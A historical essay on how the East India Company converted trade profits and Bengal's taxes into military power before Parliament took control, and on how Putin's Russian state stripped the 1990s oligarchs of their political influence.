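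The Company paid its sepoys directly. It later added pensions, with half pay after 22 years' service in Madras and land grants for retired soldiers in Bengal. This reduced but did not remove the risk that its army would break up. In 1764 Major Hector Munro executed about two dozen sepoys for a mutiny partly over pay. Two years later many of the Company's British officers in Bengal tried to resign together over a cut in their allowances.

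### How the Company took Bengal

Bengal was India's richest province. In June 1756 its ruler, the nawab Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's base at Calcutta, which the Company had been fortifying against his wishes. Robert Clive, a Company officer, retook the town in January 1757 with troops from Madras and a Royal Navy squadron under Admiral Charles Watson.

Siraj also had enemies at his own court. The Jagat Seths, a banking family, handled much of Bengal's tax money and controlled its mint, and they feared that he would take their fortune. They had helped an earlier nawab seize the throne in 1740, and now they supported Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's senior commanders. The plotters needed soldiers whom Siraj could not disperse, and Clive had such soldiers nearby.

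Mir Jafar promised the Company 10 million rupees, worth more than £1 million, and promised further sums to the people of Calcutta and the British forces. He therefore hired the Company's army, rather than the Company buying him, and offered to pay with money from Bengal's treasury.

On 23 June 1757 Clive met Siraj's army near Plassey. Roy puts Clive's force at 3,000 men, 900 of them Europeans, and Siraj's at about 50,000. Most of Siraj's soldiers took no part, because their commanders were in the plot. Roy quotes the historian K. M. Panikkar, who called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". Siraj fled, Mir Jafar's son had him killed, and Mir Jafar became nawab. Clive accepted about £234,000 for himself.

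The Jagat Seths gained little from the new government. Mir Jafar could not pay all he had promised, and in 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim. In 1763 Mir Qasim had the two heads of the family killed. The Company later moved the treasury to Calcutta and stopped needing their bank. The family had one of the largest private fortunes in India and had twice helped to choose a nawab. But they had no soldiers of their own, and once the nawabs and the Company were in power, neither had to protect them.

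Mir Qasim had given the Company three districts, whose taxes were to support its troops. He soon quarrelled with its employees, who traded on their own account and refused to pay his duties. He built up a new army, lost a war with the Company in 1763 and fled to Awadh. The next year he returned with the ruler of Awadh and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. At Buxar in October 1764, about 7,000 Company troops defeated nearly 40,000, by the National Army Museum's count. The Company had no bargain like the one at Plassey, so this victory is better evidence of its army's strength.

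In August 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, in exchange for 2.6 million rupees a year. Bérubé (2020), in *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788*, writes that the grant also burdened the Company with the judicial and military duties of a territorial empire. The Company now held powers delegated by both the emperor and the British Crown. Only the Crown could still take back the powers it had granted, because the emperor had no army capable of doing so.

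### Taxes that paid for more conquest

Before 1765 the Company's income came mainly from trade. Bowen (1987), in *Lord Clive and Speculation in East India Company Stock, 1766*, reports that it paid a dividend of 6% a year in the early 1760s. That came to about £190,000 on its capital of £3.2 million. Bengal's net revenue rose from £606,000 in 1764–65 to £2.55 million in 1766–67, about thirteen times the dividend, though a dividend is only a rough guide to trading profit.

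Some Maratha infantrymen earned eight rupees a month in 1800, according to Roy. At that wage and ten rupees to the pound, £190,000 would have paid about 20,000 men for a year, and £2.55 million about 265,000. The Company could not have employed that many, because it also had to pay for officers, guns, horses and the government of Bengal. Even so, Bengal could support one of the largest armies in the world, while trade could support only a few coastal garrisons.

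The Company used the taxes to pay soldiers, who defeated neighbouring states. It then annexed land, which brought in more taxes, or made the defeated ruler pay for a Company force in his territory. Some rulers accepted this second arrangement, called a "subsidiary alliance", without a war because they feared another power more. According to the South African Military History Society, the largest British army in India was stationed mostly in Awadh, whose ruler paid for it. Roy calculates that these payments took about 74% of Awadh's revenue between the mid-1780s and 1792. In 1801 the Company made Awadh hand over roughly half its territory in place of the payments.

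The Company also collected more from land it already held. Bengal's landlords, the *zamindars*, collected tax from the peasants and passed part of it on. Many kept armed men, and the nawabs had struggled to make them pay. The Permanent Settlement of 1793 fixed each landlord's tax and gave him a property right that he could sell or mortgage. If he did not pay, the Company auctioned his estate. Within a few years most of the old military landlords had gone, and bankers and officials had bought much of their land. Revenue rose from around £2 million under the last nawabs to more than £5 million about 25 years after the Company took over. Roy attributes the whole increase to the Company taking a larger share from landlords, since the land did not produce more.

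The people of Bengal had no say in this. A famine in 1769–70 killed millions, perhaps as many as ten million. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, thought at least a third of the population had died. He told the directors that the Company had nevertheless collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768.

The table's army figures come from several sources, and its Indian revenue figures are Roy's estimates. The encyclopedia entry *Indian Army* gives the sizes of the Company's three regional armies in 1763 and 1805. The 1778 figure is from *Recruitment and Reform in the East India Company Army, 1760-1800* (1975), and the 1824 figure is from NIOS, India's open-schooling institute. The 1778 and 1857 figures include royal troops. The British revenue figures are approximate.

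| Period | Soldiers | Revenue of British India | British public revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1757 | 3,000 at Plassey | Very little | £8 million |
| Mid-1760s | 18,230 (1763) | £3 million | £11 million |
| Late 1770s | 81,019 (1778) | No estimate | £11 million |
| 1800–05 | 154,500 (1805) | £8 million (1800) | Over £30 million |
| 1818–24 | 200,000 (1824) | £13 million (1818) | £55–60 million |
| Early 1830s | 130,000 (1832) | No estimate | £50 million |
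| 1853–57 | Over 250,000 (1857) | £21 million (1853) | £55–60 million |

The counts do not all cover the same troops. The National Army Museum puts the Company's army at 250,000 in the early nineteenth century, but Roy gives a standing army of 153,000 in 1808. The larger number may include irregular soldiers and the forces of allied states. On any count, the army grew enormously and faster than revenue. Between the mid-1760s and 1805, the number of soldiers rose more than eightfold, while revenue nearly tripled.

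Allies' payments covered part of the gap, and loans covered much of the rest. In 1796–97 the Company's direct military spending was 81% of its Indian revenue. Its interest-bearing debt rose from 120% of annual revenue in 1793 to more than 300% in 1809. Lenders accepted this because they expected the Company to keep collecting taxes.

Its rivals could not do the same for long. The revenue of the Peshwa, the leading Maratha ruler, fell from about £4 million in 1765 to £2.1 million in 1813, and the Company annexed most of his lands in 1818. When Indian rulers needed soldiers, they gave commanders more rights over land, which left less revenue for the next war. Roy warns that the accounts of Indian states are scarce and hard to read, and his total for them in 1800 is partly an extrapolation. But the states' combined revenue clearly fell over the century, while the Company's rose.

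### What commercial wealth contributed

Profits from trade bought only a small part of the empire. Roy finds that the Company raised 90% of its war finance in India, although interest rates in England were about half as high. The Company gained most of its territory after 1765, when it was paying for its army and conquests with taxes and loans backed by taxes.

Trade mattered more before 1765, when it paid for the forts, the early garrisons and the force that Clive brought from Madras. Without a profitable business, the Company would probably not have been in Bengal when the Jagat Seths and Mir Jafar needed an army. Trade also gave the Company ports with shipbuilders, blacksmiths and merchants who could supply an army at short notice, and control of nearly all of Bengal's saltpetre, the main ingredient of gunpowder.

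The British state helped the Company most when the Company was in the greatest danger. Watson's ships made it possible to recover Calcutta, and the Royal Navy limited what France could send to India. In February 1760, royal soldiers made up 63% of the British force outside Arcot, in the south, according to *Recruitment and Reform in the East India Company Army, 1760-1800*. The Company usually paid for royal regiments while they served in India, but it could not have recruited and trained equivalent troops in time. The French company had a similar strategy but weaker support at sea, and it was defeated, which suggests that the British state's help was decisive. We cannot be sure from only two companies, especially since the French one was also poorer.

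Later the Company depended less on royal troops in its wars against Indian states. Europeans of all kinds made up only about 13% of the 81,019 soldiers in India in 1778. Ships could not conquer Mysore or the inland Maratha states. Those wars required a large Indian army for decades, which the Company funded with taxes and loans.

Roy attributes much of the Company's success to geography. In 1795 the Company collected about £52 in land tax per square mile in Bengal, compared with about £33 in the Peshwa's territory in 1800 and £14 in what remained of Mysore after its defeat in 1799. The coast was also less prone to famine than the interior, so the Company could feed its army and recover from defeats. But Bengal's nawabs had ruled the same rich land without conquering India. Roy argues that the Company, as an outsider, had no old obligations to landlords and commanders and was freer to break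 their power.

He also argues that many Indians preferred the Company, saying in a review by the magazine Open that it came to rule India "because many Indians wanted it to rule India". Bankers and merchants had good reason to want protection from raids, and they moved money and businesses to Calcutta, Bombay and Madras. This helps explain why the Company could borrow, but it is little evidence of what the peasants who paid the taxes wanted. Even the bankers could not foresee in 1757 how much power the Company would gain.

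The conquest was also a poor investment for most shareholders. Clive and other employees brought home fortunes from gifts and private trade, while the Company went into debt to pay for their wars. The directors repeatedly ordered governors to stop expanding the Company's territory, but orders took at least five months to arrive, and a governor could always claim that war was unavoidable.

### How Parliament took control

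The Company paid for its privileges long before it had an empire. In 1693 it spent more than £80,000 on bribes and gifts to keep its charter. Parliament investigated and sent Sir Thomas Cooke, who had run the Company, to the Tower of London. In 1698 Parliament gave the trade to a rival group that offered to lend the government £2 million, and the two companies eventually merged. The united Company lent the government another £1 million in 1744 to extend its charter. Such payments could prolong the Company's privileges, but the government could ask for more at each renewal.

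The revenues of Bengal made ministers take a much closer interest in the Company. Clive had expected the grant to raise the share price. According to Bowen, he sent his agents a letter in cipher from Madras in April 1765, four months before the emperor signed, telling them to put all his available money into Company stock, and as much as they could borrow. They borrowed £54,600. When news of the grant reached London a year later, the price rose, and politicians such as Lord Holland bought shares too. Shareholders pushed the dividend up to 10% and then to 12.5%, which Bowen thinks the Company could hardly afford.

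In 1767 the Company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year, and Parliament passed an act restricting its dividend. The payment equalled what shareholders would receive from a 12.5% dividend. It was less than 4% of British public revenue, so the Treasury did not depend on it.

The Company soon could not pay it. By 1770–71 it was spending £1.09 million on its military in Bengal and £2.12 million on other things there, while Bengal's net revenue was £2.01 million. In June 1772 a London bank failed and credit became scarce across the city. The Company taxed a territory larger than Great Britain, but it had large bills from Bengal to pay and warehouses full of unsold tea, so it had to ask the government for a loan.

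Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million in 1773, suspended its annual payment to the government and limited its dividend to 6% until it repaid the loan. That year's Regulating Act named Warren Hastings as governor-general, with four councillors, and created a royal court in Calcutta. The act required the directors to show ministers their correspondence about revenue, war and administration. It also banned the Company's employees from taking presents from Indians, though too late to affect Clive.

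Lord North, the prime minister, would have preferred to take over the territories but faced opposition in Parliament and the City of London. Around a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held Company stock at some time in these years, and some had made their money in India. They did not act as a single party. Clive and Laurence Sulivan, the most powerful director, fought each other for control of the Company. In 1763 Clive divided £100,000 of stock among friends to create 200 votes at £500 each, but still lost the election of directors.

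In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill by Charles James Fox that would have given the government of India to commissioners named by Parliament. The Company campaigned against the bill, and the bill's opponents warned that Fox's allies would use thousands of appointments in India to buy support. King George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for the bill as an enemy. The House of Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed the government. The Company's money helped the campaign, but the king's intervention probably mattered more.

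The Company supported William Pitt, the new prime minister, in the election of 1784. His India Act then created a Board of Control of ministers and other royal advisers, which could read and change the directors' orders and send secret instructions about war. As *Recruitment and Reform in the East India Company Army, 1760-1800* notes, shareholders also lost their power to reverse the directors' decisions. The Company kept its trade and the right to appoint most officials. Its political allies had thus won it better terms than Fox offered, but ministers now had the final say over policy.

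Bérubé treats Parliament's changes to the Company's taxation and army between 1765 and 1788 as the foundation of a new British empire in India. For example, the directors had refused to pay for royal regiments that ministers wanted to send to India, so Parliament passed a law in 1788 that let the Board take the cost from the Company's Indian revenues.

The Company also depended on the government for the British soldiers it trusted most. It could hire sepoys without asking London, but it needed permission to recruit in Britain. In 1777 it told the government that it had sought 2,695 European recruits the year before and found only 728, even with agents in Germany. In the 1790s Henry Dundas, the minister responsible for India, complained about the quality of the Company's recruits, and the government withdrew its licence to recruit. Between 1798 and 1802 only a fifth of new European recruits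 for India went to the Company.

Parliament removed the Company's commercial privileges in two stages. The Charter Act of 1813 opened most of the Indian trade to other British merchants, who had campaigned for it, and declared that sovereignty over the territories belonged to the Crown. The act of 1833 ended the Company's trade altogether, including its valuable monopoly on British trade with China. The Company continued to govern India on the Crown's behalf, and its shareholders received a guaranteed dividend of 10.5%, or £630,000 a year, from Indian taxes.

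In May 1857 sepoys of the Bengal Army mutinied at Meerut, near Delhi. Their grievances included pay, distant postings and fear for their caste and religion, and many peasants and dispossessed rulers joined them. British troops, including reinforcements from overseas, and Indian soldiers who stayed loyal took more than a year to defeat the revolt. Parliament blamed the Company, whose main defence was a petition drafted by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, one of its senior officials. In 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territories and armies to the Crown.

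By then the Company's directors could not have resisted even if they had wanted to. Their army's officers were British subjects with property and families in Britain, and they expected to retire there. Indian soldiers had just fought a war against British rule and had no reason to fight for one set of British rulers against another. Some of the Company's European soldiers protested in 1859 because nobody had asked them about the transfer, and about 10,000 took their discharge. They wanted a bonus for re-enlisting and did not want to restore the Company.

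Company money had probably helped delay direct rule, but ministers had their own reasons to wait. The Company bore the costs and much of the blame, and no party wanted its opponents to control the Indian appointments. The shareholders did better than the directors. They lost the power to govern but, in Winters's terms, defended their wealth. They collected their guaranteed dividend until 1874, when the government bought them out at £200 for each £100 of stock.

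### Other companies with armies

Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states arose because European rulers wanted overseas trade and power but lacked the money and officials to pursue them. A charter cost a ruler little, and investors took most of the risk. They also argue that Europeans did not succeed in Asia through superior weapons, since the early companies were weak and depended on the goodwill of local rulers. The Company's defeat in 1690 supports this argument better than its victory at Buxar does, though by Buxar it was fighting mostly with Indian soldiers.

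Distance also helped. Companies in the Atlantic, closer to home, faced more government interference and more competitors. By the nineteenth century European states could afford to govern colonies themselves, and people increasingly thought that states should handle war and government and leave trade to private firms. Phillips and Sharman conclude that company-states had become unnecessary and hard to justify. Their account explains the English Company's gradual loss of privileges better than the timing of its end, which depended on the revolt of 1857.

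The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, began with about ten times the capital of its English rival. It used force earlier and more often, and conquered the Banda Islands in 1621 to control the supply of nutmeg. But its forts and wars were expensive, and the spice trade declined. A war with Britain in the 1780s cut off its ships and left it deep in debt. The Dutch state took it over in 1796 and let its charter lapse at the end of 1799. Unlike the English Company, it never acquired a tax base as large as Bengal's.

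Governments revived the model in the late nineteenth century but kept tighter control. Cecil Rhodes, who had made a fortune in diamonds, obtained a royal charter for his British South Africa Company in 1889. Its armed settlers occupied Mashonaland the next year, and in 1893 its forces used machine guns to conquer the Ndebele kingdom. Both territories are now part of Zimbabwe. Rhodes was also prime minister of the Cape Colony, so he had money, political office and an armed force at the same time.

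In 1895 Cecil Rhodes tried to overthrow the government of the Transvaal, an independent republic with rich gold mines. He and his partners smuggled weapons to Johannesburg, where foreign mine workers and businessmen were supposed to rebel. Leander Starr Jameson, who administered the British South Africa Company's territory, waited on the border with about 500 men, mostly company police. The rebels were divided and postponed their rising, but Jameson invaded anyway on 29 December. His men failed to cut the telegraph line to Pretoria, the capital, and Transvaal forces surrounded them four days later.

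Rhodes had to resign as prime minister, and the British government put the British South Africa Company's armed forces under an imperial officer. The Ndebele rose against the Company in March 1896, while most of its police were in prison, and it needed imperial troops to regain control. Rhodes kept his fortune, and the Company kept its charter. It governed Southern Rhodesia until 1923 and paid its shareholders no dividend in that time.

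## How the Russian state subdued its oligarchs

After 2000, the Russian government imprisoned one of the men who had become rich in the 1990s, drove two more abroad and took over their most important companies. Most of the others kept their fortunes by not opposing the president. The British Parliament had been more generous to the East India Company's shareholders when it ended the company's rule, letting them keep their dividend and later buying them out at a good price.

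A large fortune consists mostly of legal claims. The owner of an oil company holds an entry in a share register, which lets him appoint the directors, who hire managers and guards. People respect that entry because a court would uphold it and the police would enforce the court's decision. But the same officials can cancel it, and the government does not have to outspend the owner to do so. A prosecutor brings charges, a judge freezes the shares, and bailiffs sell them to someone else.

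Wealth is therefore weakest against the state, which its owner would need to control. In a dispute between two companies, the richer one can hire better lawyers, but neither commands the police. An owner who challenges the people who control the courts and police gives them a reason to seize the wealth he is using against them. He can move some of it abroad, but the oilfields and television stations that give him influence at home have to stay.

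Confiscation also harms governments by frightening investors, and in some countries independent judges would prevent it. Russia's courts were too weak to stop it, and the oligarchs had acquired their companies in ways that made their ownership easy to attack.

### How the fortunes began

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia quickly privatised thousands of state companies, often in exchange for vouchers it had given its citizens. Many Soviet-era managers ended up owning the firms they ran. Guriev and Rachinsky (2005) explain in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* that younger outsiders had usually started in the late 1980s, when they could buy goods at fixed state prices and resell them at close to market prices. By 1992 most of them owned trading companies, banks or investment funds, so they had cash when the state began to sell.

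The most notorious sales came from a scheme called loans for shares, which the banker Vladimir Potanin proposed in 1995. The government was desperate for money. By September it had raised only about $36 million of the $1.9 billion its budget assumed from privatisation that year. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, describes how the government borrowed about $800 million from selected businessmen and gave them stakes in 12 companies as security. If it did not repay the loans by September 1996, the lenders could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. It did not repay, and most of the lenders sold the shares to themselves.

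The lenders often ran the auctions as well, and they disqualified rivals who had offered more. The oil company Surgutneftegaz held its auction in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won.

| Company | Stake | Winner | State received | Market value, October 1995 | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | 45% | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | $160 million | $291 million | 45% |
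| Sibneft | 51% | Boris Berezovsky | $107 million | $128 million | 16% |
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | Vladimir Potanin | $230 million | $264 million | 13% |
| Surgutneftegaz | 40% | Its own managers | $88 million | $288 million | 69% |
| LUKoil | 5% | Its own managers | $41 million | $383 million | 89% |

These figures are Treisman's estimates, and he considers most of the discounts unremarkable. He cites a study of ten other emerging markets, in which governments sold shares for about 34% less than investors paid a day later. This comparison makes the Russian auctions look better than they were, because their organisers rejected higher bids and because a controlling stake is usually worth more than the market price of its shares. But he is right that the largest discounts went to Soviet-era managers who already ran their companies, and that the 12 stakes together made up only 8–10% of a very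 small stock market.

The buyers also risked losing their money. The Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, was the favourite to win the presidential election of June 1996, and investors expected him to annul the sales without compensation. Berezovsky, who had made his first fortune selling cars, looked for foreign partners and found none. One of his associates said that the investor George Soros had told Berezovsky the shares were worth nothing. The low price therefore partly reflected the risk of confiscation.

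### The bankers and the 1996 election

The lenders had a strong interest in President Boris Yeltsin's re-election, because they made the loans before the vote and could sell the shares only after it. Early in 1996, when polls gave Yeltsin less than 10%, several rival bankers agreed to support him together and paid for campaign staff and advertising. Vladimir Gusinsky had won nothing in the auctions, but he too used NTV, the leading private television channel, which he owned, to support the campaign. Yeltsin beat Zyuganov in the second round by 54% to 40%.

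Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister, thought Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without loans for shares. Treisman doubts that the tycoons needed that incentive to back Yeltsin, since they already had good reason to fear the Communists. He also cites a report by David Hoffman of The Washington Post that the tycoons made a net profit from the campaign through special deals in cheap government bonds, so some of the campaign money seems to have come from the state. The tycoons may have made the difference in a fairly close election, but Yeltsin also had a sitting president's power over state television and public spending.

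Yeltsin rewarded two of the oligarchs with posts. Potanin became a deputy prime minister in August 1996, and Berezovsky became deputy secretary of the Security Council, which advises the president on defence and policing. Yeltsin removed Potanin after seven months and Berezovsky after about a year.

By then the alliance had broken up over the July 1997 sale of a quarter of Svyazinvest, the state telephone company, in which Potanin's group outbid Gusinsky's. Gusinsky and Berezovsky used their newspapers and television channels to attack the ministers responsible, and revealed that five members of the privatisation team had taken advances of $90,000 for chapters in a book. Treisman finds it ironic that the quarrel was over an honest sale, in which the state got a high price.

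### Did seven men control half the economy?

In a 1996 interview with the Financial Times, Berezovsky claimed that he and six other bankers controlled half of the Russian economy, and journalists repeated the claim for years.

Treisman checked Berezovsky's claim by adding up the 1996 revenues of the seven men's main industrial companies, treating the men as full owners even where they only managed a stake for the state. The total was about 6% of GDP. He thinks their banks, television channels and shipping companies would probably not raise it above 10%, and that profits oil companies shifted to trading firms could conceivably raise it to 15%. Even that is less than a third of the share Berezovsky claimed. Only three of the seven had won anything in the loans-for-shares scheme.

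The oligarchs' share of the economy was much larger a few years later. Guriev and Rachinsky used a 2003 World Bank survey that identified the owners of about 1,700 large firms, and found that 22 business groups accounted for 39% of the firms' sales and 42% of their jobs. These percentages cover only large firms in selected sectors, so they overstate the groups' share of the whole economy. A more cautious estimate is that the groups controlled at least 30% of industry, because they made 39% of sales in the study's 32 industrial sectors, which produced about three-quarters of Russia's industrial output. They had 72% of oil and 80% of aluminium, but only 1% of natural gas, which state-controlled Gazprom dominated.

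Braguinsky cautions in *Postcommunist Oligarchs in Russia* that this is largely a snapshot of a few groups, and the dominant groups did change quickly. Guriev and Rachinsky count seven or eight groups that dominated business under Yeltsin. The 1998 financial crisis destroyed two of them, and by 2004 the leaders of two others were in exile and the leader of another was in prison.

The oligarchs thus grew richer as they lost political power. In 1996 seven men with perhaps a tenth of the economy helped keep a president in office and received government posts. By 2004 the 22 groups were far richer, and the 26 Russians on Forbes's list of billionaires had fortunes equal to 19% of GDP, but Guriev and Rachinsky thought the oligarchs no longer had any political influence. Their wealth bought far less power than before because a different president was using the state's powers against them.

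### Gusinsky and Berezovsky lose their channels

Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer who had run its successor, the FSB, became acting president when Yeltsin resigned at the end of 1999, and won the election in March 2000. The Committee to Protect Journalists wrote in *European Court of Human Rights condemns Russia in media case* (2004) that Gusinsky's television channel, NTV, had criticised the government, particularly over the war in Chechnya. Putin maintained that the authorities were acting against Gusinsky because of financial wrongdoing and that press freedom had nothing to do with it, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL.

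According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004), Gusinsky's holding company, Media-Most, was in a dispute with Gazprom over its debts. After Gazprom broke off negotiations, special units of the prosecutor's office and the FSB searched Media-Most's offices. On 11 June 2000 investigators summoned Gusinsky as a witness in another case, and when he arrived two days later they jailed him on suspicion of fraud. While he was in prison, the acting press minister, Mikhail Lesin, offered to have the charges dropped if he sold Media-Most to Gazprom at a price Gazprom would set.

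Gusinsky was released after three days but could not leave the country. On 20 July he signed the sale agreement. An annex, which Lesin also signed, promised an end to the prosecution. Six days later the investigator closed the case, partly on the grounds that Gusinsky had "voluntarily" transferred his shares to a state-controlled company. Gusinsky left Russia the same day, and Media-Most then refused to honour the agreement because he had signed it under duress. Prosecutors opened a new case over the company's loans, and in April 2001 Gazprom took control of NTV.

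The court accepted that investigators had reasonable grounds to suspect Gusinsky of fraud. But it ruled unanimously that they had detained him unlawfully and had used the prosecution to intimidate him. The judgment came three years after he lost NTV and awarded him €88,000 for legal costs.

Berezovsky's fall is more surprising, because he had helped Putin to power. In 1999 he helped create the party that supported Putin, and ORT, the main state television channel, attacked Putin's rivals. Berezovsky owned 49% of ORT and greatly influenced its news. In May 2000 he was still boasting that he had helped persuade Yeltsin to resign, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian moguls cry uncle as Putin puts squeeze on*. In July he gave up his seat in parliament and announced a "constructive opposition" to Putin. After ORT criticised Putin over the sinking of the submarine Kursk in August,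 Berezovsky came under pressure to give up his shares. He left Russia that autumn and sold the shares to his former junior partner, Roman Abramovich, who was on good terms with the Kremlin.

In 2012 Berezovsky lost a London lawsuit accusing Abramovich of forcing him to sell a large stake in Sibneft for too little. He had no written proof that he owned the stake, and the judge accepted Abramovich's account that he had been paying Berezovsky for political protection. Berezovsky's income had depended on his access to the Kremlin, and once he lost that access he had no enforceable claim.

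### The meeting in July 2000

Two days after investigators dropped the charges against Gusinsky, Putin received 21 businessmen in the Kremlin. Neither Gusinsky nor Berezovsky was invited. Lambroschini (2000) reported that the businessmen had asked for the meeting because they were frightened. Prosecutors had threatened to reverse the privatisation of Norilsk Nickel, and Khodorkovsky had told a Swiss newspaper that he might be arrested at any time. The politician Boris Nemtsov, who arranged the meeting, proposed that the government suspend criminal investigations of the oligarchs in return for their promise to obey the law. The Kremlin refused to sign any such agreement.

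Guriev and Rachinsky describe the outcome as an unwritten pact. Putin would respect the oligarchs' property and leave the privatisations alone as long as they paid taxes and did not use their political power against him. A week later, 57% of Russians told pollsters they had heard of the pact. But it bound only the oligarchs, because no court would enforce it against the president. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Kremlin Changes the Oligarchs' Diapers … for Which They Thank the President*, Putin gave no assurance that the investigations would stop, and he reminded his guests that they had created this kind of state themselves.

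Putin had promised to keep all the oligarchs at equal distance. On the day of the meeting, Jensen (2000) wrote that the campaign had so far hit the Kremlin's opponents and spared businessmen close to it. Abbas (2001), in *The Head of State Meets the Oligarchs…*, records that the police had also raided LUKoil and companies belonging to Potanin and Abramovich, but only Gusinsky and Berezovsky had to leave the country. The political analyst Vyacheslav Nikonov later summarised Putin's message in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Government Will Not Take Over Economy, Putin Says*: politics belonged to Putin, the tycoons should at least pretend to pay their taxes, and he had all of them under investigation in case they forgot.

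### The break-up of Yukos

Mikhail Khodorkovsky did not keep to the pact. By 2003 Yukos was Russia's most valuable company, and he was the country's richest man. In February of that year, at a televised meeting, he told Putin that corruption was widespread and questioned a purchase by the state oil company Rosneft. He and his partners also funded opposition parties. He was planning to merge Yukos with Sibneft and was talking to American oil companies about selling them a large stake, a sale that would have made the company harder to confiscate. Historians disagree about which of these mattered most to Putin, and he may also have wanted the oil.

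Police arrested Khodorkovsky's partner Platon Lebedev in July 2003. On 25 October armed agents boarded Khodorkovsky's plane at a Siberian airport and arrested him for fraud and tax evasion. The tax authorities then sent Yukos bills for past years that eventually came to more than $20 billion, and courts froze its assets, which made the bills much harder to pay. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, which produced about 60% of the company's oil. An unknown firm with an address in a provincial town bought it for $9.35 billion, and Rosneft bought the firm within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Rosneft acquired most of what was left. Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison, until Putin pardoned him in 2013.

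Guriev and Rachinsky value the stakes of Khodorkovsky and his partners at $24.4 billion, about 6% of Russia's GDP. Berlusconi and Thaksin had each won office with a fortune of around 1% of their country's GDP, so Khodorkovsky did not fail for lack of money. Destroying Yukos was also expensive for Russia, because capital flight rose and investors became more cautious. Guriev and Rachinsky think Putin accepted that cost to prove that he would carry out his threat against anyone who broke the pact.

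Yukos's owners later had more success before international judges than in Russian courts. In *Khodorkovskiy v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights upheld several of Khodorkovsky's complaints about his detention but did not find it proven that his prosecution was political. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that Russia had set out to bankrupt Yukos, and awarded its main shareholders $50 billion. Russia has refused to pay. The shareholders can pursue Russian state property in other countries, but foreign courts cannot return the oilfields to them.

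### Why the oligarchs did not act together

The oligarchs had joined forces in 1996, and they could still do so after 2000. According to Guriev and Rachinsky, the oligarchs took over the main business association and used it to lobby, often successfully, for lower taxes. But they did little to protect Gusinsky or Khodorkovsky. When business leaders asked Putin about Khodorkovsky's arrest, he refused to bargain over it, and they dropped the matter.

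Rivalry partly explains why the oligarchs did not unite against the state. Gusinsky and Berezovsky had been enemies for much of the 1990s. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *No Camelot*, Yeltsin's former security chief claimed that Berezovsky had once tried to have Gusinsky murdered. The oligarchs' business interests also differed. Steel exporters wanted Russia to join the World Trade Organization, while owners of car factories wanted to keep import duties high. When the state attacked one tycoon, others could also hope to buy his assets.

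Even tycoons who trusted each other would have had good reason to keep quiet. Suppose 21 of them expect the government to seize one fortune, and each thinks he is equally likely to be the victim. Each then expects to lose about 5% of his wealth (1/21) by staying quiet. If he would keep his fortune when an open challenge succeeds and lose everything when it fails, he should join only if its chance of success is above 95%. If he expects the government to seize ten fortunes, his expected loss from staying quiet rises to 48%, and a challenge with a chance of just over 52% becomes worthwhile. Putin's repeated promises not to reverse privatisation therefore helped keep the oligarchs divided, even though nobody could hold him to them.

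The public would not have defended the oligarchs either. In a July 2003 poll cited by Guriev and Rachinsky, 88% of Russians said that all large fortunes had been made illegally, 77% wanted to revise the privatisations at least partly, and 57% wanted criminal investigations of the rich. An elected president could gain votes by arresting a billionaire. This hostility also made the oligarchs wary of democracy, because a freely elected parliament might have taken more from them than Putin did.

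Many of their businesses also depended on official favour. Banks had grown by handling government money, and oil companies exported through state pipelines. Gusinsky had borrowed with Gazprom as his guarantor, so the state had leverage over him before it charged him with a crime. Nikonov told the Los Angeles Times that the Kremlin had appointed these men as oligarchs. That fits most of the seven, but it is exaggerated, since several oligarchs on Guriev and Rachinsky's list built their companies without special help.

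Rivalry, unpopularity and dependence explain why the oligarchs protested so little, but even a united group could not have resisted the police by force. The oligarchs employed thousands of guards, including former KGB officers, but these could protect them only from other private citizens. Gusinsky's security force alone numbered about a thousand. In December 1994 Yeltsin's bodyguards followed his convoy to his Moscow office and made his guards lie face down in the snow. Gusinsky called a friendly official in the city's counter-intelligence service, who sent men to help him. The men withdrew when they realised they were facing the president's bodyguards, and Yeltsin dismissed the official that day.

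In early 2000, the oligarchs did have influence over the two television channels that most Russians watched. If Gusinsky and Berezovsky had defended each other then, they could have made the first arrest much more damaging for a new president. By the time Khodorkovsky needed allies, the state controlled both channels.

### The men who replaced them

Power passed to officials and to businessmen who owed their position to Putin. In 2000, Aris noted in *Vladimir Putin* that former KGB colleagues were already receiving influential posts. Igor Sechin, an aide to Putin since the early 1990s, became chairman of Rosneft in 2004, a few months before it acquired Yuganskneftegaz. Sergei Chemezov, who had served with Putin in the KGB in East Germany, came to run the state arms conglomerate Rostec. Others were personal friends who had no known career in the security services. Arkady Rotenberg, once Putin's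 judo partner, became a billionaire largely through state contracts, including the one for the bridge to Crimea.

More money now flowed from business to the rulers than from the rulers to business. Guriev and Rachinsky describe the 2003 restoration of a palace near St Petersburg, which oligarchs funded with "voluntary" donations of $10 million each. It cost $300 million, although a private firm had offered to do it for $56 million. The ruling party also raised $150 million from oligarchs that year. Donors in the United States hope for favours in return for such payments, but the oligarchs paid mainly to be left alone.

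The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested how much influence the rich still had. A few hours after it began, Putin told leading businessmen at a televised meeting that he had had no choice but to invade, and they had to accept it, according to the Inquirer's *Under Putin, uber-wealthy Russians still rich but far less powerful*. Western governments froze many tycoons' assets, partly in the hope that they would press Putin to stop. Mikhail Fridman, one of Berezovsky's seven, said publicly that he had no such power, and nothing since suggests he was wrong.

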